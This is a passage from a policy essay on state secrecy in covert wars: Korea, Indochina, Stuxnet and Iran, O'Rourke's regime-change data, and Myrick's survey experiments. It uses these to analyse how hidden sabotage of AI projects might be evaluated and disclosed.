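North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. On 1 November, swept-wing jets surprised UN aircraft near the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China. The pilots were Russian, although official American accounts described them as Chinese, as a Washington Times (2003) review of a history of the air war noted. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two nuclear powers, were now fighting each other directly, and Soviet crews took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953.

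Figures for the size of the Soviet force range from 26,000 to 70,000 people, mainly because some count those present at one time and others count everyone who served. Fandom's *64th Fighter Aviation Corps*, a wiki article on the unit that ran the Soviet effort, gives its strength as 26,000 in 1952. Winter-Levy quotes a similar CIA estimate from the time of as many as 30,000 Russians. Schuessler's review for H-Diplo/ISSF puts the total for the whole war at 40,000 to 70,000, which is higher because twelve fighter divisions rotated through the corps. Most of these people were not pilots, and many worked the radar stations and anti-aircraft guns along the Yalu.

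The Soviet Union lost 335 aircraft and 120 pilots, according to HistoryNet. Soviet records credit Soviet crews with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft, but the US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air-to-air combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) describes the Soviet claims as grossly exaggerated.

According to the same article, Stalin feared American bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. Soviet jets carried North Korean markings, and their pilots were supposed to speak Korean on the radio, reading from phonetic lists of common messages. Commanders barred them from flying over the Yellow Sea, where UN forces might have captured anyone who bailed out. When Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh came down in UN-held territory in May 1951, he shot himself to avoid capture. The pilots did not keep to the language rule in combat.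 *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) repeats a veteran's recollection that in their first real fight they forgot their foreign commands and, except for the swear words, most of their Russian too.

At the end of March, the CIA's *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951) reported that the US Air Force had intercepted urgent conversations in excellent Russian between fighters and ground controllers. It called this the first acceptable evidence that Russians were flying in the war, which officials had suspected for some time. The CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952) summarised a later analysis of radio traffic, which found that Chinese pilots flew only a tenth of the MiG-15 jets that fought between March and May 1952.

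From then on the secret hid the fighting from both publics but little from either government, and the Truman administration helped keep it. John Davies of the State Department had predicted that Moscow would hold back because it knew it was "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy". Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, worried that hawks would push the United States into a wider war in Korea that did not serve its interests. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Truman kept the Soviet role secret to avoid a domestic outcry.

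These fears were reasonable in the spring of 1951. Crane, in *Killing Vultures, Containing Communism, and Venting Pressure*, cites polls from around that April in which a third of Americans favoured a general war with China. A majority wanted air attacks on Manchuria, the Chinese region where the Soviet pilots were based. On 6 April, about a week after the CIA's report, Truman ordered nuclear weapons and bombers to Okinawa. A few days later he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in the Far East, which caused a political uproar. On 12 April Soviet fighters shot down three American B-29 bombers and damaged seven in one raid. An announcement that month that Russians were killing American airmen could have been very dangerous.

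American analysts also read the Soviet intervention as limited, as Carson's theory predicts. In a March 1951 report, the CIA expected Moscow to do no more than protect Chinese and North Korean supply lines. By 1952, according to an estimate in the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, the intelligence agencies thought a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. They judged in the same estimate that Moscow thought it could send more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk, but they doubted that it thought the same about UN-held territory, where Soviet-manned aircraft would bring a grave risk of global war. The analysts drew these conclusions largely from where the pilots flew, so the geographical limit may have reassured Washington as much as the disguise did.

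Other things also kept the war limited. Neither government wanted a global war, and Truman openly resisted the hawks when he dismissed MacArthur. Preble suspects that officials overestimated how warlike the public was, and points out that less than six months before intervening, those officials had concluded that Korea was not worth a war. Some Americans who wanted to bomb Manchuria might also have changed their minds if they had known Soviet airmen were there. Even so, Korea is probably the best case for the view that secrecy can prevent escalation, because the rival government already knew, public anger was high, and exposure would have put two nuclear powers openly at war.

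Because of the concealment, Americans debated the war without knowing one of its most important facts. From May to mid-June 1951, two Senate committees held joint hearings on MacArthur's dismissal and the fighting in Asia. Crane reports that senators spent much time on the surprising capabilities of the MiG-15 and on whether Manchuria should stay off limits. Voters who followed the hearings did not know that their government had identified Russians flying the MiGs, so they were accepting a risk of war with the Soviet Union that only officials understood. Preble quotes a State Department memo recommending that the government "leave ourselves free" to take limited military action against Soviet forces without asking Congress to declare war.

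The secret came out gradually. In September 1953, less than two months after the armistice, the commander of the US Fifth Air Force told reporters that whole formations of Russian-flown MiGs had fought in Korea. His remarks appear in *SOVIET PILOTS IN KOREA*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. In 1983, the US Air Force's official history still suggested that the pilots were Chinese. Soviet veterans began to describe their part in the Soviet press in 1989, and the CIA did not release its March 1951 report until 2010. The danger of a wider war in Korea cannot explain most of that delay, though the wish to protect American eavesdropping methods may explain some of it. Most Americans who had been adults during the war learned the full story too late to hold anyone responsible.

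### Laos and Cambodia

In 1954 legislators had a chance to object to an American air attack while it was still being planned. The US military wanted to bomb the Communist forces besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to Crane, President Eisenhower mused about a single strike in unmarked planes, though he recognised that "we'd have to deny it forever". General Matthew Ridgway argued that air power would fail and ground troops would have to follow, and the press covered his study of what such a war would need. Leading members of Congress shared his worry and insisted that allies take part. Britain refused, and the raid never happened. Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant to intervene, but Congress clearly made it harder for him to do so.

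Legislators had much less influence over the war in Laos. An agreement signed at Geneva in 1962 made the country neutral and required foreign troops to leave. North Vietnam kept forces there anyway and moved supplies through Laos to the war in South Vietnam. The CIA armed a local, largely Hmong force to fight the North Vietnamese. American aircraft began bombing Laos in 1964 and had dropped more than two million tons by 1973.

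The governments most involved knew what was happening. The Laotian prime minister had agreed to American help, and North Vietnam denied having troops in Laos, so it could not easily complain that they were under attack. American officials argued that the Soviet Union, which had co-chaired the Geneva conference, could overlook violations that Washington did not admit. This resembles the tacit collusion in Korea and explains why officials avoided a public announcement, but it gave them little reason to withhold the facts from senators in a closed meeting.

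A Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington held closed hearings on Laos in October 1969. A few legislators, including Symington, had already heard about parts of the war, but the hearings gave senators a much fuller picture. In December Congress barred the use of defence funds to send American ground combat troops into Laos or Thailand. The ban had a limited effect because it did not cover the bombing. Informing the senators did not lead to a wider war.

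The government published a heavily censored transcript the following April. By then President Nixon had publicly acknowledged American air operations in Laos and said that no American stationed there had ever died in ground combat. Reporters soon found that an army captain, Joseph Bush, had been killed in a ground attack in 1969. Partial disclosure had given the public too favourable an account of the war.

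In Cambodia, officials went further and falsified the military's own records. From March 1969 to May 1970, American B-52 bombers flew about 3,800 sorties against North Vietnamese bases on the Cambodian side of the border with South Vietnam, dropping more than 100,000 tons of bombs. Crews were briefed on targets in South Vietnam, but as they approached, radar operators on the ground directed them to coordinates in Cambodia that a courier had brought from Saigon. The operators then destroyed the evidence and reported that the bombs had fallen on the original targets. A separate, more secret channel carried the true results to a small group of officials that did not include even the civilian secretary of the air force.

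Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to avoid forcing Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, to object publicly to the bombing. Sihanouk disliked the North Vietnamese presence but claimed to be neutral, and historians still dispute how far he accepted the raids. North Vietnam said little because it did not admit to having troops there. People living near the bases knew that bombs were falling. In the United States, a handful of senior legislators heard about the raids informally, including Richard Russell, who had led congressional opposition to the Dien Bien Phu raid. Congress as a whole never had a chance to vote on the bombing.

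William Beecher of The New York Times reported American raids on Cambodia in May 1969. The story caused little public reaction, but the Nixon administration had the FBI tap the telephones of officials and journalists to find his source. Cambodia's parliament removed Sihanouk in March 1970. On 30 April, Nixon announced that American troops were entering the country and told the public that the United States had until then respected Cambodian neutrality.

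The strongest evidence that secrecy was also meant to keep doves at home uninformed is that the false records remained in use after Sihanouk's neutrality no longer needed protecting. By then he was in exile and American troops were fighting openly in Cambodia. In 1973, when senators asked about the bombing, the Pentagon gave them figures that omitted the earlier raids. According to Schuessler's review, even Carson uses Vietnam to illustrate the theory that leaders hide wars from a reluctant public. The administration had reason to expect resistance, because the invasion of Cambodia had set off protests across the country, and National Guard troops had killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio.

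Hal Knight, a former air force major who had supervised one of the radar crews, exposed the false reports. He had received orders to burn documents and eventually wrote to Senator William Proxmire. He testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973, more than four years after the first raid, and the Defense Department then confirmed the bombing.

Some of the legislation usually linked to these disclosures came before them. Congress responded to the invasion of Cambodia, which was public, by barring ground troops and military advisers from the country in a law signed in January 1971. A law signed on 1 July 1973 cut off money for all American combat in Indochina from 15 August, two weeks before Knight testified. The discovery of the false records then strengthened support for the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto that November. Congress acted mainly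 against operations it knew about, and the earlier raids had ended before most members could vote on them.

In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against impeaching Nixon for concealing the bombing of Cambodia. Some members argued that Congress shared the responsibility, partly because a few of its leaders had known. Informing them had not stopped the bombing, but it later helped protect Nixon. Telling only the Gang of Eight about some covert actions today carries a similar danger, even though the president must approve such actions in a written finding.

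Secrecy does not seem to have prevented escalation in Cambodia. It may have spared Sihanouk a public quarrel with Washington for a year, but a ground invasion, a civil war and three more years of American bombing followed. In Laos, secrecy may have made it easier for the Soviet Union to stay out, but Moscow had its own reasons to avoid a war with the United States there.

### Iran, Israel and the United States

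After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran secretly supplied weapons to militias that attacked American troops. The Bush administration at first concealed Iran's role, then publicised it in 2007. Preble observes that the disclosure produced no great demand for war with Iran, although the weapons had contributed to the deaths of at least hundreds of American soldiers. This counts against the claim that publics respond to such news by demanding escalation. But many Americans were tired of the war in Iraq by then, so the same news might have had a different effect in 2003.

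Over the same period Israel and the United States were trying to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Their best-known operation was Stuxnet, and journalists have reported that American officials hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran openly. A 2015 agreement limited the programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and covert attacks became frequent again. The table lists some of the main Israeli and American acts, whether the attacker officially acknowledged each at the time, and what followed. The acts did not always cause the events that followed them.

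| Date | Act | Acknowledged? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Researchers discover Stuxnet | No | Cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, which American officials blamed on Iran |
| 2010 to 2012 | Killings of Iranian nuclear scientists | No | Attempts to bomb Israeli diplomats in 2012, which Israel blamed on Iran |
| January 2020 | An American drone kills General Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad | Yes | Iran openly fires missiles at American troops in Iraq, and both sides then stop |
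| April 2021 | Sabotage causes a blackout at the Natanz enrichment plant | No | Iran starts enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade |
| 1 April 2024 | An air strike kills Iranian officers at a consular building in Damascus | No | Iran fires more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel |
| 19 April 2024 | A small strike near the Iranian city of Isfahan | No | Iranian officials play it down and do not retaliate |
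| October 2024 | Israel bombs Iran after a second Iranian missile attack | Yes | No direct Iranian retaliation for months |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombs Iranian nuclear sites | Yes | Twelve days of open war |

Open war resumed in 2026 and brought the strikes on data centres in the Gulf and at Sharif University.

Secrecy seems to have helped after the strike near Isfahan. Israel's leaders wanted to respond to Iran's first direct attack on Israel. They chose a small target and said nothing officially, which let Iranian leaders tell their public that little had happened. In the H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, Carson sees a similar pattern in 2019 and 2020, when American and Iranian observers could read a covert response as a wish to calm things down and an open one as an invitation to further conflict.

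The other events do not consistently follow this pattern. Israel did not acknowledge the Damascus strike, but Iran had little doubt who was responsible and retaliated openly. The United States acknowledged killing Soleimani, and Israel acknowledged its October 2024 raid, but neither attack led immediately to full-scale war. The damage an attack does, and whether each side can stop without humiliation, may matter more than whether the attacker admits it.

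The covert campaign may have delayed open war, but it did not prevent it. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the war of June 2025, and sabotage gave Israeli and American leaders an alternative to bombing. But the 2015 agreement also reduced the pressure to attack for several years, and the Gaza war that began in October 2023 transformed the conflict between Israel and Iran. Sabotage may also have made war more likely. Iran presented its move to 60% enrichment as a response to the attack at Natanz, and its growing stock of uranium enriched to that level became one of Israel's main justifications for attacking in 2025.

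Citizens had few chances to judge the covert part. Customers of American banks lost access to their accounts at times between 2011 and 2013, when Iranian hackers overloaded the banks' websites. If this was retaliation for Stuxnet, as many analysts suspected, customers were suffering the effects of an operation their government would not discuss. Within a week of the open attack in June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to require congressional approval for further hostilities against Iran. Senators had to take a public position, though only after the attack. They could not debate Stuxnet publicly in the same way, because no president had admitted to it.

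### Why the historical record can mislead

Carson's theory fits 12 of 16 interventions, but this tally measures whether governments acted as if they wanted to limit a war, not whether hiding an intervention succeeded in limiting one. The interventions come from the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and none of these grew into a large war between major powers. To test whether secrecy prevents escalation, a researcher would also need to study wars that did grow and check whether governments had been less secretive in them. Interventions in the same war also affect one another, so 16 of them provide less evidence than 16 separate wars would.

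The surviving records are uneven too. Reiter notes that half a century after the Soviet Union's involvement in Vietnam, there is still no official account of its role, no reliable count of Soviet troops or deaths, and no firm answer on how often Soviet crews fired missiles themselves instead of training the North Vietnamese to do it. Such gaps can distort conclusions as well as leave them incomplete. Reiter cites a study finding that researchers may underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism, because authoritarian governments are better at hiding attacks on their soil. Carson adds that widely used datasets on international conflict have misstated who fought in some wars, so statistical studies that use them repeat the error.

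Evidence about the Korean War improved greatly once both sides began to open their files. The Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) gives the Soviet unit's account of why its fighters became less effective. Historians of the Stuxnet attack on Iran have no comparable records yet. The CIA took 59 years to release its first report on the Soviet pilots, and at that pace American documents on Stuxnet would appear in the late 2060s. Until then, the history depends heavily on leaks, and the officials who leak often want to defend a decision or take credit for it.

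Operations that nobody discovered are missing from the record. Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) concludes that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, but it could not have counted an intervention that stayed completely hidden. Such an intervention could have been a harmless success or a serious abuse. Exposed operations may therefore mislead readers about both how often secrecy fails and how much harm it does.

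Historians also cannot know whether disclosure would have led to a wider war. Nobody knows what Americans would have demanded if Truman had announced in April 1951 that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea. Documents showing that officials feared an outcry are good evidence that the fear was sincere, but not that it was correct. Officials who hid an operation for less creditable reasons also had an incentive to write about escalation. The Cambodia case is revealing because officials stayed silent long after the 1970 invasion, when their stated reason for secrecy no longer applied.

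### Where AI would differ

In Korea, the United States could help keep the Soviet secret because its own military had collected the evidence. If an AI company's staff discovered sabotage first, they could tell the press or their investors before officials had decided whether to stay silent. A government that wanted to overlook the attack to keep the peace might not be able to. The attacker therefore could not count on the kind of cooperation from its rival that helped keep the secret in Korea.

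Commercial targets would also make it harder to recognise that an attack was limited. Soviet pilots stayed on their side of the front line, so American analysts could see on a map that Moscow was holding back. Sabotage of AI has no front line, and if a fault spread from a model under development to a cloud service that hospitals use, the victim might not know whether the attacker had intended it. States could agree on limits, such as leaving shared services alone, but those limits could reassure the victim only after it found out exactly what had happened.

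Knight was one of a few people who handled the false radar reports, and he was subject to military discipline, yet he eventually told a senator. Sabotaging an AI project, or investigating the damage, could involve many civilians who can change employers and talk to colleagues at rival firms, which makes lasting secrecy less likely. Disclosure may still come too late for accountability, since Knight's came after more than four years and an AI project might be finished or ruined much sooner.

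Leaders may also see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their country's existence, and Schuessler doubts that restraint lasts when the stakes are that high. Iran is a closer comparison than Korea or Laos because Israeli leaders have long described an Iranian nuclear weapon as such a threat. They attacked Iran covertly for years, then turned to open war when they decided covert attacks were no longer enough. This is only one case, though, and the Gaza war had changed the region by then.

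## Records of results: whether secret programmes are honestly evaluated

A government that attacks a rival in secret needs to know what its attacks have achieved to decide well whether to continue, stop or turn to open force. Secrecy makes this harder to find out because it excludes many of the people who would ordinarily point out that a policy was failing.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls the failure to evaluate policies honestly "non-evaluation". *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018), a study of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, gives examples. Until the mid-1970s, the White House committees that supervised covert action usually had six to twelve members. Henry Kissinger preferred to telephone the members of one of them, the 40 Committee, individually. It approved more than forty covert actions in 1973 and 1974 without meeting in person,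 so its members had little chance to hear one another's doubts. CIA analysts and diplomats stationed in the target country sometimes objected to an operation, but the officials in charge dismissed their objections.

The agency that runs a secret operation also supplies most of the evidence about how it went. Even honest officers may judge their own work generously, and no newspaper or opposition party can contradict them. If the operation fails, the file stays classified, and the people planning the next operation may never read it. Outside analysts may be working from false figures, as senators were in 1973, when their totals for the bombing of Cambodia left out fourteen months of raids.

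Secrecy can make a plan worse, as well as the review of it. Officials who expect a failure to stay hidden have less reason to prepare for one. Frank Church's Senate committee concluded that policymakers are substantially more likely to act recklessly when they believe nobody will ever learn of their decision.

### The American record of regime change

O'Rourke set out to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She collected thousands of declassified documents from national archives and presidential libraries, and included a case only if at least three primary documents supported it. She counted each campaign against a country as one case, so several coup attempts in Guatemala count once. The list contains 64 covert attempts and six overt ones.

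The side the United States backed took power in 25 of the 64 covert cases (39%) and in four of the six overt ones. Results varied widely by method. Some campaigns used more than one method, so the rows below add up to more than 64.

| Covert method | Campaigns | American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination plots | 3 | 0 |
| Support for armed or dissident groups | 35 | 4 |
| Promotion of democratic movements in authoritarian states | 8 | 4 |
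| Coups | 13 | 9 |
| Interference in elections | 16 | 12 |

The United States had the least need for operations against its own allies, yet about 70% of these succeeded, compared with about 10% of those against Soviet allies. Many operations also did not stay secret. In more than 70% of cases, someone publicly accused the United States of meddling at the time.

Even when operations succeeded, rivals later violently removed about half of the governments they had brought to power. O'Rourke also found that, in any ten-year period, the United States had about a 5% chance of a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force between two states) with a country it had not targeted. The chance was about the same after a successful covert operation, but 50% after a failed one. About 40% of targeted countries had a civil war within ten years, twice the usual rate.

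The United States may have picked targets where trouble was already likely. O'Rourke tried to correct for this by comparing each target with similar countries that the United States had left alone. Failed operations were still followed by significantly more disputes and civil wars, while successful ones were not. This kind of matching can only account for measured differences, so it does not prove that the operations caused the trouble.

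The success rates need similar care. An operation counts as a "success" if the American-backed side took power, whether or not American help was the reason, and some of the parties that won elections had already been ahead in the polls. The comparison with overt operations is even weaker, because there were only six of them, four came after a covert attempt had failed, and presidents generally used open force only when they expected to win quickly.

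Operations that nobody ever discovered could also be missing from O'Rourke's data. She thinks these are probably few, and mostly small failures. The "Family Jewels", a collection of potentially incriminating activities that the CIA compiled for its director in the 1970s, contained no case she had missed, which is reassuring about the years it covers. However, she left out several suspected operations, including a possible coup plot in Iraq, because she could not find documents to confirm them or rule them out.

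For a secret conflict over AI, the success rates for overthrowing governments matter less than the record of exposure and damaged relations, because sabotaging a technology project is a different task. It is also harder to tell whether sabotage has worked than whether a government has fallen, since an AI project can fall behind for many other reasons.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the closest precedent for secretly sabotaging a technology programme, and analysts still disagree about how well it worked. The most cited estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. The paper uses international inspectors' quarterly reports to estimate that Iran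 replaced about 1,000 of its 8,692 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

These centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors told the institute that failure rates could reach 10% a year, or about 870 machines at a plant of that size. That is a little over 200 in three months, so losing 1,000 in roughly that time was unusual. Albright and colleagues also found that motor speeds written into the worm closely matched those of this type of centrifuge. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the losses but could not rule out badly made parts.

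The same inspectors' reports showed that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose in the months when the centrifuges were failing. In a February 2011 update to its analysis, the institute called the attack's effect "significant" and thought it had rattled the Iranians, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But the institute also concluded, in a passage of the update quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

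Other scholars think Stuxnet achieved less. The political scientist Jon Lindsay wrote that it produced, "at best", "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato Institute, which quotes him, adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argues that the worm revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and that the number of centrifuges rose after the worm was discovered.

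Part of the disagreement over Stuxnet is about what to measure. The same reports can be used to call it a success, based on the number of broken centrifuges, or a failure, based on the size of the uranium stockpile. A third measure is efficiency. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that Iran was producing more enriched uranium than a year earlier but needed disproportionately more centrifuges to do it. Lasting damage from the worm might explain this, but so might poor engineering.

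Any estimate of the time gained depends on a guess about how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack. The aim is also uncertain. Albright and colleagues thought the attackers had failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number without being noticed.

The governments that know most about the results have not published what they know. Iran has records of what broke, but its leaders had reason to play down the damage, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad spoke only of problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. The attackers presumably know what they intended, but neither the United States nor Israel has released an official assessment. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes the available record as opaque and selective.

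Stuxnet should have been relatively easy to evaluate, because international inspectors were visiting the plant, counting the centrifuges and publishing the totals every few months. Yet specialists still disagree about whether the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme, made little difference or helped it. Sabotage of AI companies would probably be harder to evaluate, because no inspectors count their failed training runs.

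### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure in AI

Training an advanced AI model can go wrong in many ordinary ways. Chips fail, data contain errors, and a design that worked on a small scale may work less well on a larger one. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers, who test their models constantly, to notice fairly easily when one performs worse than it should. Finding the cause is much harder, because tampering with training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

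The attacker also can't easily tell which disappointing results it caused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of a rival's ambitious training runs disappoint without interference, and that sabotage raises this to 60%. An agency that attacked ten runs would expect six to disappoint and might report six successes, though on average three of those six would have disappointed anyway.

Now suppose saboteurs attack one run in twenty. Out of 1,000 runs, they attack 50. Of those, 30 disappoint, as do 285 of the other 950. The chance that a disappointing run was attacked is then only about 10%. A developer would usually be right to blame its own engineers, and would therefore miss most of the real attacks. Something similar happened in Iran, where, according to Aanonsen, managers at the enrichment plant were convinced that human error had caused the damage.

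The agency could learn more by attacking more often. If 30% of runs normally fail, six or more failures in ten runs would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence that sabotage was having some effect. But in the earlier example, ten hidden attacks carried a combined 9.6% risk of escalation, which is a large risk to take to find out whether a policy works. The agency would also need to know the normal failure rate, and AI companies have little reason to publish their failures.

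An agency with a spy inside the project, or continuing access to its network, could avoid much of this uncertainty by watching the engineers try to fix the problem. The uncertainty is greatest when an operation is subtle and leaves the agency no way back in. Such operations are also the most likely to stay hidden, so sponsors may know least about the results of the attacks that carry the least risk of exposure.

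### How hidden sabotage could mislead everyone else

This reasoning suggests two further effects, though there is no known case of either. First, legislators and analysts judge American export controls on advanced chips partly by how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If secret sabotage were causing some of the lag, the controls would appear to work better than they do.

Congress might then keep or tighten controls that reduce American chipmakers' sales and achieve little. If the sabotage later stopped working, Chinese companies would start to catch up, and the public might conclude that smugglers had defeated the controls. The few officials who knew the real cause could not correct the mistake without revealing the operation, and some might be content to let it stand.

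Secrecy can also mislead safety investigators. When an AI model begins to behave strangely, the cause could be a flaw in its training method or tampering. Investigators who do not know that tampering is a realistic possibility may blame the method. The developer might then abandon a sound technique, other companies might do the same, and a regulator might write rules against a danger that did not exist.

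The opposite mistake, blaming sabotage for a failure caused by an unsafe method, could be worse. Once people know that states sabotage AI projects, a company whose model has behaved dangerously can suggest that a foreign government was responsible. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, and the company might keep using the unsafe method. If a government admitted in general terms that it had a sabotage policy, either mistake would still be possible, but investigators would know to check for both sabotage and unsafe methods.

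### Checking the intelligence behind an attack

The decision to attack also depends on an estimate of how close a rival is to a dangerous breakthrough. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states are likely to get this estimate wrong. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres fairly well, but progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, which are much harder to see. A breakthrough could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to confirm, or in one of many laboratories they were not watching closely. Spying to find out might itself provoke the rival, which cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to measure its progress or steal its work.

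Such errors could lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate China's progress. In one of Arnold's hypothetical examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. The main real example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. One surprise does not show that better monitoring is impossible, particularly as leading Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to examine.

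Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage would have reason to spread false information that understated its progress. This would also spoil any evaluation of past attacks. An agency that sabotaged a rival's project and then saw signs that it was struggling would be inclined to report a success, though the rival might only be pretending. The rival could then work undisturbed.

It is not obvious who could check the intelligence. Legislators would see mostly what the agencies chose to show them. Engineers at American AI companies are probably the best judges of whether a foreign project is close to a breakthrough, but their employers would benefit if a competitor failed. University researchers have less of a conflict of interest, but few hold security clearances, and those who do may find it harder to speak publicly about the subject.

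### Whether secret reviews can be candid

Defenders of secrecy can reply that officials are often more honest in private. A minister who publicly admits that a programme is failing helps political opponents and gives the rival state useful information, so public assessments tend to be defensive. Public debate can also exaggerate success. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that when Barzashka examined the evidence on Stuxnet, she found many claims that it had crippled Iran's centrifuges but little verifiable evidence.

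O'Rourke's documents partly support this reply. In 1954, during the operation to overthrow Guatemala's government, the CIA director Allen Dulles told President Eisenhower that it had a 20% chance of success. Eisenhower told him afterwards that this figure had persuaded him, and that 90% would have made the decision much harder. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, supported the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 although he saw only "a marginal probability of success". Few politicians would say such things in public about an operation they supported.

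These officials seem to have judged the chance of success more realistically than the consequences of failure. They accepted poor odds because they expected a failed operation to stay hidden and do little harm, but most operations led to public accusations, and the failed ones were often followed by conflict. Officials considering AI sabotage could likewise accept that it might fail but wrongly assume that failure would do no harm.

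An internal review from 1952 is a good test of whether candour changes policy, because in it the State Department's Policy Planning Staff honestly assessed a policy it had helped to supervise. The United States had been supporting resistance groups in Eastern Europe since 1949, in the hope of overthrowing communist governments. The staff reported that it had "become impossible, with only the existing techniques and contacts", to operate there. They thought police control was so complete that resistance could probably exist only in people's minds.

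Yet O'Rourke dates the campaigns against Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and several other countries to 1949–1956, so they continued for about four years after the report. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, Ryan Grauer points out that the United States then began three more campaigns against communist governments between 1958 and 1961. These also relied on supporting dissident groups, and they also failed. Grauer considers several explanations, including changes of president and the secrecy itself, and finds none fully convincing.

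According to another reviewer, Jenna Jordan, officials stopped judging the operations in Eastern Europe by whether a government fell and began judging them by whether they slowed Soviet exploitation of the region and kept popular resistance alive. These new aims may have been sensible, and they could explain why the programme continued after such a bad report. They could also have been an excuse for its earlier failure, and because the programme was secret, the public could not ask which it was.

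A later review had no more obvious effect. In 1969 a study President Nixon had commissioned concluded that covert operations "can rarely achieve an important objective alone" and could at best win time or create favourable conditions for open measures. The following year his administration backed a failed coup attempt in Chile. Secret reviews can therefore be candid, but officials can easily ignore them when outsiders don't know the findings.

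A government could make such reviews harder to ignore without publishing them. Before the first attack on an AI project, the agency could write down what it expected to achieve, by what date, and which result would lead it to stop. It could give this record to the intelligence committees, who would notice if the aim later changed. A separate group of analysts, with no operation of their own to defend, could also estimate the progress of several foreign projects without being told which ones the agency had attacked. If the sabotaged projects looked no further behind than the others, the agency would have trouble claiming success.

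## Survey experiments: how citizens judge operations their government hid

Leaders who order a secret attack have to guess how voters would react if they found out. Ordinary opinion polls are a poor guide because people who say they dislike covert action may object to the secrecy, expect the operation to fail, or suspect that it involves something unsavoury. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more Americans favoured open military action than covert action, but the poll could not show why.

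A survey experiment can separate these reasons. Researchers randomly give people different versions of the same story, so a difference in the average answers probably comes from whatever the researchers changed. The political scientist Rachel Myrick ran three such experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. No published experiment appears to test reactions to sabotaging a foreign AI project, so any lesson for AI has to come by analogy.

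### Myrick's three experiments

Each participant read about two fictional crises. In one, a dictator was torturing his people and threatening the region while rebels failed to overthrow him. In the other, a civil war was about to spill into neighbouring territory. The US government intervened in both, informing the public about one operation and keeping the other "completely secret from the American public". Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (disapprove strongly) to 7 (approve strongly), then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

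Each experiment also tested a circumstance that might make secrecy less acceptable. In the first, the government sent the rebels either a small military force or money and weapons. In the second, it always sent a force, but some participants read that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering. The third was like the first, except that in the stories where the government hid the operation, military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome.

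The table gives the effects in points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before people knew the result | Secrecy, after they knew it | Success instead of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: force or aid | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2: public opposition or no information about it | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3: secrecy with no operational advantage | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Participants preferred openness, but once they knew the result, whether the operation succeeded mattered roughly 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as whether it was secret. Asking for a second rating right after revealing the result might have led participants to focus on the result. Myrick therefore repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who gave only one rating at the end, and secrecy mattered even less.

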